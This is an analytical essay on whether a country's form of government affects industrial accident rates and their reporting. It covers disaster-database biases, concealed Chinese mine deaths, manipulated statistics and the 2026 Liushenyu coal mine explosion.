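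Sanctions also vary in severity. Governments tend to reserve the longest and harshest ones, including bans on spare parts and technical help, for authoritarian states, while a trade dispute between two democracies may bring little more than a tariff on steel. If harsher sanctions do more damage to safety, accidents would rise more in sanctioned autocracies even if their governments enforced safety rules as well as democracies do. A convincing comparison would need democracies and autocracies under similarly severe sanctions, and there may be few such pairs.

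### Harm in rich and poor countries

The evidence on wealth is clearer for the harm that accidents do than for how often they happen. Burgherr and Hirschberg (2008) compiled accidents that killed at least five people in the coal, oil, gas and hydropower industries from 1969 to 2000. They found 1,870 accidents and 81,258 deaths, with 79.1 percent of the accidents and 88.9 percent of the deaths in less developed countries. On these figures, the average severe accident killed about 49 people in less developed countries and 23 in developed ones. But a single catastrophe on the scale of China's 1975 Banqiao dam failure, which killed tens of thousands of people, could account for much of that gap. The figures are also not adjusted for how much energy each group of countries produced.

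*The Risk Implications of Globalisation* examined 105 major industrial disasters since 1971 and also found significantly more deaths per disaster in industrialising and developing countries. It tested two theories of how industrial risk spreads. The data supported the theory that social and political conditions make the same hazards deadlier in poorer countries, rather than the theory that modern risks reach everyone and mainly affect technically advanced countries. Possible reasons for the higher death tolls include fewer specialist doctors, more people already in poor health, and heat that makes protective clothing hard to wear. The sample contains only major disasters, so it is evidence about how much harm they do but not about how often accidents happen.

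Comparisons of energy accidents often divide the world into members and non-members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most members today are democracies, but a gap in accident records between the two groups is mainly a gap between rich and poor countries. Portugal and Spain were dictatorships when they became founding members in 1961, and Greece and Turkey remained members under military rule. India has been a democracy for nearly all of its independent history but has never been a member, so its accidents are counted with China's among the non-members.

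Rich democracies also differ widely from one another. According to figures collected by PEER, an American environmental campaign group, the fatality rate of workers in the United States was about three times that in Britain. Deaths from chemical exposure were more than ten times as common, and deaths from explosions nearly four times. PEER also cites the reinsurer Swiss Re, which put losses in American refining and petrochemicals at about three times those in the European Union, where the industry is of similar size. Losses in the rest of the world were close to the European level. Insured losses depend partly on how much insurance firms buy, and PEER was campaigning for stricter rules. Still, a threefold gap between two wealthy democracies is as large as many differences that people attribute to the form of government.

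Voters can also make a technology more dangerous by opposing it. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes a study of nuclear power after Chernobyl. Democracies built far fewer new reactors after 1986, but demand for electricity kept rising, so they ran their old ones past the planned retirement dates. Incident reports showed that plants running past those dates were more likely to have accidents. Such a country may have fewer reactor accidents in total, because it has fewer reactors, but more accidents per reactor-year. The fall in construction was not limited to democracies, since it also appears in the data for all countries together, but public opposition probably did more to stop new reactors where governments faced elections.

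### Evidence from storms, earthquakes and epidemics

Natural disasters are useful for comparison because no government can prevent an earthquake. Any political effect must come from preparation and response. According to Tselios and Tompkins, Kahn's influential study of death tolls (2005) found that rich countries do not suffer fewer natural disasters than poor ones. But Yamamura lists Kahn's study among several that link democracy and better governance to lower death tolls.

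Other research on natural disasters suggests that democracy protects people only where the administration is competent. Elections give politicians a reason to promise shelters and warning systems, but officials have to build and maintain them. If the same is true of industrial safety, a regression with separate terms for democracy and state capacity, but no interaction between them, will not show it. The democracy coefficient will average a benefit in well-run states with little or none in badly run ones, and may be close to zero.

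The largest estimated benefit of democracy is a reduction in epidemic deaths. Political scientists using V-Dem's data estimate that democracies have about 70 percent fewer of these deaths than other regimes, other things being equal. They attribute this mainly to free elections and to legislatures and other bodies that constrain the executive. Epidemics, like famines, last long enough for public pressure to change what a government does, so the result is better evidence that democracy reduces the harm from slow disasters such as chemical pollution than that it prevents explosions.

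### Why regime and wealth are hard to separate

None of the technological-disaster results described here estimates how accident rates differ between democracies and autocracies of equal wealth and state capacity. On present evidence, wealth predicts how many people an accident kills better than regime type does. Neither has strong statistical support as an explanation of how often accidents happen, and the data are consistent with a moderate effect of regime type in either direction.

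Tselios and Tompkins name the Gulf monarchies of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait among rich countries with a low probability of disaster, and Nepal and Bangladesh among poor countries with a high one. This is what we would expect if wealth mattered more than political freedom, but the comparison is rough. The figures combine natural and technological disasters, and the Gulf states have small populations and are far from the Himalayan earthquakes and the cyclones of the Bay of Bengal. Tselios and Tompkins also list Turkmenistan and Eritrea, which are neither rich nor free, among countries with a low recorded risk.

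With so few rich autocracies and poor democracies, a regression can't estimate the effect of regime precisely. Imagine 100 countries, of which 45 are rich democracies, 45 are poor autocracies, five are rich autocracies and five are poor democracies. To estimate the effect of regime at a given level of wealth, a researcher has to compare the 45 rich democracies with only five rich autocracies, and the 45 poor autocracies with only five poor democracies. The correlation *r* between wealth and democracy in this example is 0.8, so the variance of the estimated regime effect is 1/(1 − *r*²), or about 2.8, times as large as it would be with 25 countries in each group. To get the same precision, the researcher would need about 280 countries in the same proportions, which is more than exist.

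The few exceptional countries may be unusual in other ways. Most of the rich autocracies are oil exporters with large migrant workforces, so their accidents may reflect the hazards of oil production or the weak legal position of migrants. A single bad year in one of the five could change the result. Adding more years doesn't solve this, because Kuwait in 1995 and Kuwait in 1996 are nearly the same case. Comparing each country with itself over time avoids the problem, but the result then depends on countries whose regime changed. A change of regime often brings a recession, privatisation and newspapers that are newly free to report accidents.

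## How many accidents go unreported

A regression on disaster records can only detect effects on recorded disasters. If authoritarian governments keep some accidents out of the records, their countries will look safer than they are, especially those that hide the most. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of unreported accidents, mostly in China.

### How an accident enters EM-DAT

A government decides whether to declare an emergency or appeal for foreign help, so an accident it wants to hide can usually enter EM-DAT only if at least ten deaths or 100 people affected are reported. For past events without figures, EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* also allow a description such as "the worst disaster in a country or region". If an explosion kills 14 people and injures 40, but officials announce eight deaths and nobody contradicts them, the accident stays out of the database.

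Journalists are the people most likely to contradict governments' accounts of accidents. According to *EM-DAT* (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025), the disaster database's staff work through a fixed list of sources. Between 2000 and 2023, the news agency Agence France-Presse provided figures for 9,366 entries, compared with 402 for governments' own reports. The staff use several other large sources, such as the reinsurer Munich Re, only for natural hazards, so records of technological accidents probably depend even more on the press. Agence France-Presse is especially important for tracking smaller disasters, which are also the easiest to hide. EM-DAT doesn't publish the sources behind each record, partly because the data can be politically sensitive, so outside researchers can't tell whether a death toll came from a reporter or a ministry.

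Officials can also misreport an accident as a natural disaster. In 2008, officials in China's Shanxi province announced that a natural landslide had killed 11 people. After an online complaint, investigators found that rocks and waste from an iron mine had buried 41 villagers, the Star Tribune reported. EM-DAT would have recorded the first version as a small natural disaster instead of a large technological one.

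The largest accidents are hard to keep out of the record. After a gas explosion killed at least 203 miners in Liaoning in February 2005, officials ordered local newspapers to print only what the state news agency supplied, but *Chinese media blocked from reporting mining disaster* (Taylor, 2005) reported both the blackout and the death toll to Australian listeners. Only a few months earlier, the Chinese government had begun to let the press report mine disasters promptly, according to *Media Summary Coal Mine Disasters in China*, published by the CECC, a United States government commission. Press rules can therefore change the number of recorded accidents even when the regime and the mines stay the same.

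### Why freer countries seem to have more disasters

Tselios and Tompkins found that countries recorded more disasters as they became freer, an odd result that made them suspect their data. Reporting bias is a plausible explanation. Suppose a country averages one qualifying disaster a year and EM-DAT records half of them. If disasters happen at random, the chance that EM-DAT records at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. If a freer press raises the recorded share to 80 percent, that chance rises to 55 percent, and the odds nearly double, from 0.65 to 1.23.

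The country is no more dangerous than before, yet the change is about as large as what Tselios and Tompkins found for a one-point rise in "voice and accountability" (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9). Better reporting could therefore produce the whole effect, but reporting would have to improve a lot.

Censorship is only one reason for gaps in the database. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* cites research showing that only 13 percent of disasters in Africa and 23 percent in South Asia between 2000 and 2019 had any estimate of economic losses. Poor countries often lack the staff to collect such figures. Better administrations count more of the disasters that happen, which may also be why countries recorded more of them as they brought corruption under control.

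EM-DAT recorded many more small events during the 1980s and 1990s as communications improved, and it now labels everything before 2000 "Historic" and warns against drawing trends from it. Many countries became democracies in those decades. A regression with a constant for each year accounts for the improvement in reporting that all countries shared, but not for the extra improvement in a country that had just abolished censorship.

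### China's death ceilings

In February 2004 China's work-safety regulator gave each province yearly ceilings for accidental deaths, both in total and in separate categories such as coal mines, railways, roads and fires. Provincial officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling. The regulator published the provinces' figures in the *People's Daily*. Between 2005 and 2012 reported deaths fell by about 45 percent, or nearly 8 percent a year.

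*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) tests whether officials manipulated the figures by dividing each province's reported deaths by its ceiling for every category and year. A province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths meets its target if it reports 1,300, a ratio of exactly 1, but misses it if it reports 1,301. Officials can influence safety but cannot control the exact number of deaths, so honest figures should include about as many ratios just above 1 as just below it.

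Fisman and Wang estimated the frequency of ratios on each side of 1 and compared the two estimates at the ceiling. For all accidental deaths combined, the number of cases dropped sharply just above 1, and a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The drop was also statistically significant in every other category, though it was smallest for fires and for workplace accidents that killed three or more people, which are probably harder to conceal or reclassify.

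They then repeated the test with deaths up to the end of September, when a province on course to meet its ceiling exactly would have used three quarters of it. Only coal had a clear drop in cases just above 0.75. The September figures for coal also had an even sharper drop at 1, since many provinces were already close to their ceiling for the whole year. In the other categories, the drop appeared only in the last three months, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling.

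Extra inspections would not explain such a sharp edge, although an honest official close to the limit might also have sent out more inspectors in October. If a province expects 1,300 deaths, chance alone will typically move the total up or down by about 36 (the square root of 1,300), so no amount of inspection can reliably hold the total to 1,300 instead of 1,310.

Officials could adjust the count in several ways. According to a Chinese newspaper report that Fisman and Wang cite, the authorities counted a road death as an accident only if the victim died within seven days, and attributed later deaths to natural causes. Officials near their ceiling therefore had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week, which distorted the statistics but may also have got some victims better treatment. In the AEA interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said that he and Wang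 were not claiming that deaths went unreported, only that officials found ways to fudge the numbers. He compared this to reports that police in Chicago, under pressure to reduce homicides, had reclassified some as natural deaths.

The test doesn't show how much of the 45 percent fall was real. Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out genuine improvements, because they had no reliable record of actual deaths, industrial output or spending on safety. A province with 1,340 deaths has to hide only 3 percent of them to get under a ceiling of 1,300. But the regulator based each ceiling largely on the previous year's reported deaths, so small deceptions could add up. If actual deaths had stayed constant while reported deaths fell by 8 percent a year, officials would have been hiding about 44 percent of deaths after seven years. In coal mining, at least, actual deaths almost certainly fell as well.

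The official figures also look suspiciously low. The 2005 count implies 7.6 road deaths per 100,000 people, about half the American rate, and a workplace death rate almost identical to the American one. China was much poorer and its industry much more dangerous, so Fisman and Wang suspect large-scale underreporting from the start of the programme.

Some provinces also tied the promotion of local officials to local ceilings, under rules known as "no safety, no promotion". These rules were associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of exceeding a ceiling, from a base of 19 percent, but the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Local officials may have made workplaces safer, or they may have had more reason to help their provincial superiors adjust the figures. The regulator stopped publishing the death figures after 2012, though the ceilings stayed in force.

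### Hidden mine accidents

*Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) provides more direct evidence of concealment. The researchers searched official investigation reports, court judgments and a news archive, and found 180 Chinese mining accidents that someone had tried to cover up. These accidents killed 1,053 people. In 153 cases (85 percent), the mine tried to hide the whole accident, and in the other 27 it reported too few deaths. The accidents that mines tried to hide completely killed 4.5 people on average, while those with underreported deaths killed 13.3, which fits the theory that small accidents are easier to hide.

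Most of the false death tolls were evidently meant to avoid an investigation by a higher level of government. Chinese law sorts accidents into classes, with boundaries at three, ten and 30 deaths, and higher levels of government investigate the more serious classes. In 25 of the 27 cases the false figure moved the accident down one class. An explosion at the Babao mine in 2013 killed 36 miners, but the first report gave 29, which would have avoided an investigation by the central government. In 2017 a mine in Hunan reported nine deaths when there had been ten. Ten deaths is also EM-DAT's threshold for including an accident, so an official who leaves out one death to avoid the provincial investigators may also keep the accident out of the international statistics.

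Mine owners paid for help in hiding deaths. After an accident killed three miners at the Baiyun mine in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan (about 160,000 dollars). The families received one million at once and were to get the rest in two instalments, after one month and five months, if the deaths stayed secret. They agreed to say the men had died of a stomach disease. Across the sample, compensation was typically two to three times the national standard. After an explosion killed 34 miners and a rescuer at the Lijiawa mine in 2008, mine officials moved bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, and kept the accident secret for 85 days. Local authorities took part in 30 of the 180 cover-ups, including four of the five in which at least 30 people died.

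This sample contains only cover-ups that failed, so we can't use it to calculate what share of accidents goes unreported. It has more cases after 2010, partly because court records became available in 2013. Yang and colleagues also cite a count of 89 concealed accidents that came to light in 2006, in which 204 people died. Those deaths equal about 6 percent of the roughly 3,600 coal-mining deaths in China's official figures for 2007. The true share of concealed deaths was probably higher, since some cover-ups must have succeeded.

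### What newspapers print about large accidents

When an accident is too large to hide, the government can still influence how much people read about it. *News Content in Government-Controlled Media*, a preliminary draft by Chen, Egorov and colleagues (2019), covers the 80 Chinese coal-mine accidents from 2000 to 2018 that killed at least 30 people. It counts articles in 684 regional newspapers in the two weeks after each accident. The state owns all of these newspapers, and the Communist Party manages some of them directly. The draft calls the others "independent" because they have their own management and sell mostly to private readers.

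An accident at a mine owned by the central government reflects badly on the government. If the Party wanted to play such accidents down, its papers should give them less space than accidents at other mines, which the draft calls private. But they could also get less space because readers are less interested in state mines. Chen and colleagues therefore compared coverage of accidents in a newspaper's own province with coverage of accidents elsewhere, and used the independent papers to check what readers wanted.

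New rules in 2007 made the central government investigate every accident with 30 or more deaths. From then on, Party papers ran more articles about local accidents at private mines than about those at state mines. Independent papers covered the two equally, as both kinds of paper had before 2007. Party papers covered local accidents at state mines about as much as independent papers did, but gave extra coverage to those at private mines. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a way to distract readers with failures that embarrass the state less. This fits the theory that rulers protect themselves but tolerate reporting that exposes others' failures, though the sample of 80 accidents is small.

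The basic facts of these large accidents did become public. Chen and colleagues found that newspapers printed similar death tolls, and the official list of accidents nearly matched EM-DAT's. This is some evidence that EM-DAT covers China's worst mine accidents well, but both lists would omit an accident that a mine had successfully covered up.

### COVID-19 deaths as a test of honesty

Comparing regimes directly requires a second count of deaths that doesn't depend on the causes governments report. For the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians can produce one for many countries by estimating excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number that earlier trends would predict. If a country had 60,000 excess deaths and reported 20,000 deaths from COVID-19, its undercount ratio is 3.

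In *Regime type and data manipulation*, Wigley (2024) used this ratio and two tests for invented numbers. One test was based on Benford's law, a pattern found in many natural sets of figures, where the first digit is 1 about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent. The other checked for daily counts that were too smooth, since genuine counts jump around from day to day. Less democratic countries showed more signs of manipulation on all three measures, after he allowed for factors that might cause honest mistakes. The best predictors of deliberate undercounting were a lack of free and fair elections and of independent opposition parties.

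In the study's 2022 preprint, a rise of 0.1 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy was associated with an undercount ratio about 6 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 9 percent). If this holds across the scale, a country that scores 0.2 will have a ratio about 1.4 times that of a similar country that scores 0.8, with a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.8. State capacity also mattered, as the strength of a country's health system accounted for 31 percent of the variation the model explained, compared with 12 percent for democracy.

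The method is least reliable for secretive countries, where it is needed most. One set of estimates used only the 101 countries with fairly complete death records. Most of the other sets filled the gaps with a model built on countries that had good data, which may not resemble the secretive ones. The preprint reports similar results with either approach but presents them only as suggestive. In some autocracies, the undercount was large enough to be clear despite this uncertainty. Turkmenistan's government denied that the virus was present in the country, so the country's low recorded disaster risk deserves little trust.

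*Political Regime and Suspected COVID-19 Death Data Manipulation* also concludes from data on many countries that authoritarian states probably manipulated their COVID-19 death figures. Within Russia, according to a Cato Institute research brief (2023), regions where the ruling party dominated the legislature manipulated information about these deaths more, and regions with better institutions did so less. Political competition may therefore reduce the manipulation of official figures even within an authoritarian state.

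### Correcting for missing deaths

If we know what share of deaths a country records, we can correct its figures by dividing the reported rate by that share. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy both report 10 deaths per 100,000 workers, but the democracy records 95 percent of its deaths and the autocracy only 50 percent. The true rates are 10/0.95, or about 10.5, and 10/0.5, or 20, so work in the autocracy is about 1.9 times as deadly. If the autocracy recorded 80 percent, work there would be only about 1.2 times as deadly.

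The share of deaths that each type of government records is hard to estimate. The COVID-19 estimate of 1.4 would suggest that if a democracy records 95 percent of its deaths, a comparable autocracy records about 66 percent. But recording an accident is different from recording a death in an epidemic. Establishing that someone died in an explosion doesn't require a laboratory test, so an honest mistake is less likely. On the other hand, a small accident is easier to hide than an epidemic, because a mine owner can conceal three deaths by paying three families, while a government would have to falsify thousands of records.

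Democracies also miss many accidents, especially nonfatal ones. Yang and colleagues cite a review that found workers fail to report 29 to 81 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses. Estimates of the share of road crashes that go unreported in various places outside China range from 11 to 65 percent. Many janitors in the United States did not know how to report an injury, and others feared the consequences of reporting one. In Britain, firms responded to a rise in compensation claims with more paperwork, which led to more underreporting. Assuming that a democracy records 95 percent of accidents may be reasonable for deaths, but it is much too generous for injuries. Correcting only the autocracy's figures will exaggerate the difference between the two.

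### Comparing large accidents with small ones

Without a second count, researchers can still look for missing accidents by comparing large ones, which are hard to hide, with small ones. *Incompleteness of natural disaster data and its implications* (2024) applied this check to EM-DAT's records of floods, storms and earthquakes. If *N* is the number of disasters that kill at least *F* people, the records over much of their range follow

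log₁₀ *N* = *k* − *l* × log₁₀ *F*

where *k* and *l* are constants. For floods and landslides from 2000 to 2019, *l* was 0.96, so disasters with at least ten deaths should be about nine times as common as those with at least 100. In the records for the 1950s, however, disasters of this type that killed 10 to 99 people were only about as common as those that killed 100 to 999. The study concludes that many small disasters from that period are missing.

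We could use the same reasoning to compare countries. If an industry normally has *l* = 1 and a secretive country reports ten accidents with at least 100 deaths, we would expect about 100 accidents with at least ten deaths. If the country reports only 40, then about 60 are missing. But the answer depends heavily on *l*. For earthquakes and other geophysical disasters, *l* was 0.46. With that value we would expect only 29 accidents, so a report of 40 would not be suspicious.

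Safety also affects the ratio of large to small accidents. The study attributes a recent fall in the share of very deadly floods and storms to better protection. Similarly, good fire services may stop many small accidents from becoming large. A country with poor fire services will have more large accidents for every small one, and so look as if it is hiding the small ones. A fair test would therefore compare the same industry in countries with similar equipment and emergency services. In China's case, researchers should also check for more accidents than expected with nine or 29 reported deaths, just below the boundaries between official classes.

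## China's coal mines: why deaths fell, and the 2026 Liushenyu explosion

Chinese coal mining is the best-measured case of an authoritarian state making a dangerous industry safer. China officially recorded nearly 7,000 coal-mining deaths in 2002, 931 in 2014 and 178 in 2021. Output more than doubled between 2002 and 2021, so the fatality rate fell even faster, from about 4.9 deaths per million tonnes to about 0.04.

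Mine owners hid some deaths, and provinces adjusted their totals to stay under the death ceilings, so the exact figures are unreliable. The largest accidents are a better check because they are hard to hide. Chen and colleagues counted 80 accidents between 2000 and 2018 that each killed at least 30 miners, or more than four a year. A government commentary, *Explanation of the "Hard Measures" to Prevent Major Mine Accidents*, says that China went six years without one, from December 2016 to February 2023. The earlier rate would have produced about 25 in that time. Concealment could hardly explain a gap that large, so the mines must have become much safer.

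### Fewer mines and better machines

In the late 1990s China had tens of thousands of small coal mines, many badly ventilated and worked with hand tools. The government closed most of them or merged them into larger companies. By the early 2020s, fewer than 5,000 coal mines of any size were left.

Closing small mines can cut the death rate sharply even if no mine becomes safer. Suppose, roughly as in China in 2005, that small mines dig a third of the coal and have 6 deaths per million tonnes, while large mines dig the rest and have 1. The average is about 2.7. If the large mines take over all the production, it falls to 1.

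China's rate kept falling far below 1, so the large mines must have improved too. Machines replaced many of the men who cut coal and propped up the roof, and companies installed gas sensors and drained methane from the seams before digging. Economic growth also helped, because companies could afford the equipment and young men who could earn a decent wage in a factory had less reason to work in a mine. None of these changes requires an authoritarian government.

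Authoritarian power probably made the most difference in the mine closures. Between 2008 and 2010 Shanxi, the northern province that produces about a quarter of China's coal, cut its mines from about 2,600 to about 1,000, largely by making private owners sell to bigger companies. Many owners complained about the price, but they had little hope of stopping the sales in court. A democracy would probably have taken longer. But closures, new machinery and rising incomes all came in the same years, so it is hard to say how many lives each saved.

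### The United States, Britain and India

American coal mines had about 6 deaths per million tonnes in 1900 and about 0.5 in 1970, a fall of roughly 92 percent. China's official rate fell by the same proportion between 2002 and 2012. Britain's rate was more than 4 in 1900 and about 0.6 in 1970.

But China started late, so it could buy or copy equipment that British and American engineers had spent those decades developing. Its rapid improvement is good evidence that an authoritarian state can apply known remedies quickly. It doesn't show that a democracy starting from the same point in 2002 would have been slower.

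The comparison with India is less favourable to the Chinese system. In 2005 India was poorer than China and had elections, courts and outspoken unions, yet its official rate was about 0.3 deaths per million tonnes of coal, compared with 2.8 in China. Much of that gap comes from geology and ownership. India digs most of its coal from open pits, where there is no roof to fall and gas does not build up. It also nationalised nearly all its coal mines in the early 1970s, so it had fewer small private mines to close. Its figures also leave out many deaths in illegal pits. By about 2020 both countries reported rates below 0.1, which was a far larger improvement for China because its rate had started much higher.

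### Inspectors and mine owners

In 1998 China abolished its coal ministry and handed the large state mines to the provinces. Two years later it created a national inspectorate whose local offices report to the central government. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), the economists Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie used these reforms to study Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2005. They found that death rates rose when local governments gained control of regulation, and rose more where officials and firms could collude more easily. Local officials depend on mines for tax revenue and jobs, and sometimes for bribes, so they have more to lose from closing a dangerous mine than an inspector sent from Beijing does. Other things, such as the price of coal, also changed between the periods the study compares, but the pattern is what collusion would produce.

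Fisman and Wang, who also studied the death ceilings, looked for the same problem inside companies. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), they found that workers at Chinese firms whose senior executives had held high government posts died at two to three times the rate of workers at firms without such connections. The difference also appears when a single firm gains or loses its connections, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because well-connected people go into more dangerous businesses.

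Connections seem to raise death rates by protecting firms from routine inspection, though not from the consequences of a death. In years without a fatal accident, regulators recorded fewer major safety violations at connected firms than at other firms, even though workers at connected firms were more likely to die overall. In years with a fatal accident, the difference in violations disappeared. The gap in death rates between connected and other firms was smaller in provinces where officials' promotion depended on safety targets. This is better evidence than the fall in reported deaths that the targets saved lives, though firms in those provinces also had more reason to hide deaths.

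Competition between officials can also improve safety. Xiangyu Shi and Tianyang Xi argue in *Race to Safety* (2018) that when one Chinese city reduces its mine deaths, its neighbours come under pressure to do the same, because their leaders are competing for the same promotions. However, the leaders compete on recorded deaths, so a mayor can match a rival either by preventing accidents or by hiding them.

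Outside the coal industry, a Shanxi court sentenced 41 people in October 2026 over two iron mines in Dai county, where 48 accidents had killed 54 people between 2006 and 2022. Lianhe Zaobao's *41 Jailed After Shanxi Mining Firm Concealed Accidents* reports that the owners gave officials money and goods worth more than 11 million yuan, and that some of the contractors had failed to report accidents. Nearly all of the accidents killed one person, and each was small enough to attract little attention outside the county, although their combined death toll matched that of a national disaster.

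### The 2023 collapse and the "hard measures"

The six years without a very large coal accident ended on 22 February 2023, when the side of an open-pit mine in Alxa, Inner Mongolia, collapsed and killed 53 people. The company had ignored the approved design and merged the steps of the pit into a slope that was too high and too steep, then dug heavily at the bottom. *The "2·22" Collapse at the Xinjing Open-Pit Mine* (Huainan emergency management bureau, 2024) summarises the State Council's findings that the company had illegally contracted the work to a builder without mining qualifications, that regulators had been lax, and that local leaders had let a serious hazard persist for a long time.

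More fatal accidents followed in the second half of the year. The government commentary attributes them to the recovery after the pandemic, when strong demand and high prices led mines to produce more than they safely could. In January 2024 the State Council's safety commission issued eight "hard measures" for mines as its first document of the year, and Premier Li Qiang told officials across the country that every one of them came from accidents that had killed people.

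This is campaign enforcement, meaning short, intense waves of inspection, closure and punishment ordered from above, usually after a disaster. The commentary acknowledges with unusual frankness that the campaign had to contend with the government's own demand for more coal, which mines had met by raising production and becoming more dangerous as a result.

### The explosion at Liushenyu

Gas exploded in the Liushenyu coal mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi, at 7:29 p.m. on 22 May 2026. At least 82 people died, 128 were injured and two were still missing in late September. It was China's deadliest mining accident since an explosion in Heilongjiang killed 108 people in 2009.

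The Straits Times' *Hidden tunnels, fake doors*, a Reuters report based on Chinese state media, describes what investigators found in the first four days. The mine had two sets of plans and two surveillance systems, one of each that matched its real operations and one for inspectors. Workers dug coal from tunnels that appeared on no official map, and the company paid no tax on that coal. Before an inspection, someone outside would warn the miners, who would close off the tunnels with fake doors made of wire mesh and plastic sacks, sprayed with mortar and smeared with coal ash to look like rock.

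The official log showed 124 workers underground at the time of the explosion, but there were 247. The other 123 were mostly subcontracted labourers working in the hidden tunnels without location trackers. The company had also left out gas monitors to avoid attracting attention, although regulators classed the mine as high-risk for gas explosions. Rescuers had neither accurate maps nor a list of who was missing.

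This probably also explains why the first death toll was wrong. The state broadcaster was reporting 90 deaths by 2 p.m. the next day, according to NetEase's *State Council Team to Conduct Tough Investigation of Liushenyu Accident*. That evening, Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026) reported 82 dead and nine missing. The two counts are consistent if officials had first counted most of the missing as dead, although lowering a death toll looks suspicious.

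The secrecy explanation of accidents only partly fits the Liushenyu explosion. The company hid tunnels from the state, but regulators discovered some of them in 2025 and fined the company, which carried on. According to Global Times' *State Council investigation team opens public reporting channels for Shanxi coal mine* (2026), regulators had penalised the company at least five times in five years. In the model of concealment set out earlier, an official hides an accident if exposure is unlikely. At Liushenyu, regulators had already found hidden tunnels, but the penalty was too small to deter the company, given the profit from untaxed coal.

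The hidden workforce also casts doubt on China's recent safety figures. If a roof fall had killed one unlogged man in an unmapped tunnel, the company could not have reported the death without admitting to the tunnel, so it would have had a strong reason to pay his family to keep quiet. The national mine regulator has said that similar practices are not uncommon, so the official death rate may omit such deaths. The output figures also omit the coal from these tunnels, but leaving out a few deaths changes the rate much more than leaving out a little coal.

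The Liushenyu explosion alone noticeably raised China's rate of coal mine deaths per million tonnes. Large producers dug 3.83 billion tonnes in the first ten months of 2026 and averaged 12.42 million tonnes a day in October, according to National Business Daily's *Raw Coal Output of 380 Million Tonnes in October* (2026). If they keep up that pace, the year's total will be about 4.6 billion tonnes, and the 82 deaths at Liushenyu will add 0.018 to the rate. That is almost as much as the entire American rate of about 0.02, since American mines have recently lost about ten workers a year while digging about 500 million tonnes.

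That comparison favors the United States because most American coal comes from surface mines, while most Chinese coal comes from underground. An American miner also digs several times as much coal in a year as a Chinese miner, so if both countries had the same number of deaths per tonne, the American would be more likely to die at work in any given year.

### Who investigates the inspectors

Within five days of the explosion, the State Council set up an investigation team under the minister of emergency management. The team invited the public to send information by telephone or post between 31 May and 20 June. The police had already detained the mine's controller when, on 7 June, Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation after Shanxi coal mine* (2026) reported that the head of the county's emergency bureau and two of his enforcement officers were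 under investigation. The deputy head of the provincial emergency department came under investigation three days later, according to Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026).

The most telling cases are at the national mine regulator, where four officers from Division 8, an enforcement unit in the Shanxi office, were under investigation in connection with the explosion by early July. China News Service's *Cui Ruijun Under Investigation Over Shanxi Mine Explosion That Killed 82* (2026) identified one of them as the head of the division. China had created its central inspectorate partly because local regulators were too close to mine owners. If the accusations are true, answering to Beijing did not prevent these inspectors from becoming too close to mine owners as well.

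The makeup of the State Council's team is therefore a problem. The Beijing News's *State Council Sets Up Investigation Team for Liushenyu Gas Explosion* (2026) lists the national mine regulator and the Shanxi provincial government among its members, along with the police and the official trade union federation. The regulator and the provincial government are therefore helping to investigate their own failed supervision. The team promised to examine the responsibility of regulators as well as the company, and the arrests suggest that it meant this at least for junior and middle-ranking officials. It is less clear whether the team will criticise the pressure from higher up to produce more coal.

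No final report on the Liushenyu explosion had appeared by late November 2026, which isn't unusual. When an outburst of coal and gas killed seven miners in Yunnan in December 2025, the investigators' report came out more than nine months later. Yicai's *Report Published on the Daying Coal Mine Accident in Zhenxiong, Yunnan* (2026) says that the investigators recommended action against 40 people. They also found that the mine had not changed how it worked the seam after seeing signs of dangerous gas pressure, and that its part-time rescue team took 57 minutes to assemble and had some of its equipment fail.

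In *The Dilemma of Learning from Crises* (2017), Ma Ben and Cheng Haiman studied China's published reports on its worst accidents. They concluded that investigators' focus on assigning blame limits what anyone learns, and that the lack of independent investigators makes the facts less reliable. They also found that the recommendations tend to be general and that deadlines keep the analysis shallow.

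The United States had a similar case in April 2010, when an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The owner, Massey Energy, had kept two sets of safety records, and its staff warned the miners underground when inspectors arrived. Federal inspectors had cited the mine hundreds of times in the previous year but had not closed it permanently. Massey deceived its regulator in much the same way as the owner of Liushenyu did, even though the United States has a free press and independent courts.

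The aftermath in West Virginia was different because people independent of the regulator could examine what it had done. Federal and state agencies, an independent panel and the miners' union each published a report, and the federal regulator also published a review of its own failures. Massey's former chief executive served a year in prison for conspiring to break safety rules, though Chinese courts have often punished mine owners more severely.

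### What the crackdown achieved

Two days after the explosion, the central government published stricter criteria for identifying serious hazards in coal mines, which took effect on 1 July. A week after the explosion, Shanxi's governor, Lu Dongliang, announced a province-wide campaign of "zero tolerance" for hidden workings, faked monitoring data and illegal subcontracting. Few democracies could have acted so fast or on such a scale. *Shanxi Coal Output Down by Over 100 Million Tonnes in Three Months* (Li Xiuzhong, 2026) reports that 204 of the province's coking-coal mines stopped work at some point after the explosion, and that 75 were still idle in mid-September. Shanxi's output was 31 to 36 percent lower than a year earlier in each month from June to August. The province's total fall of 107 million tonnes exceeded the national fall of about 96 million because some other provinces mined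 more.

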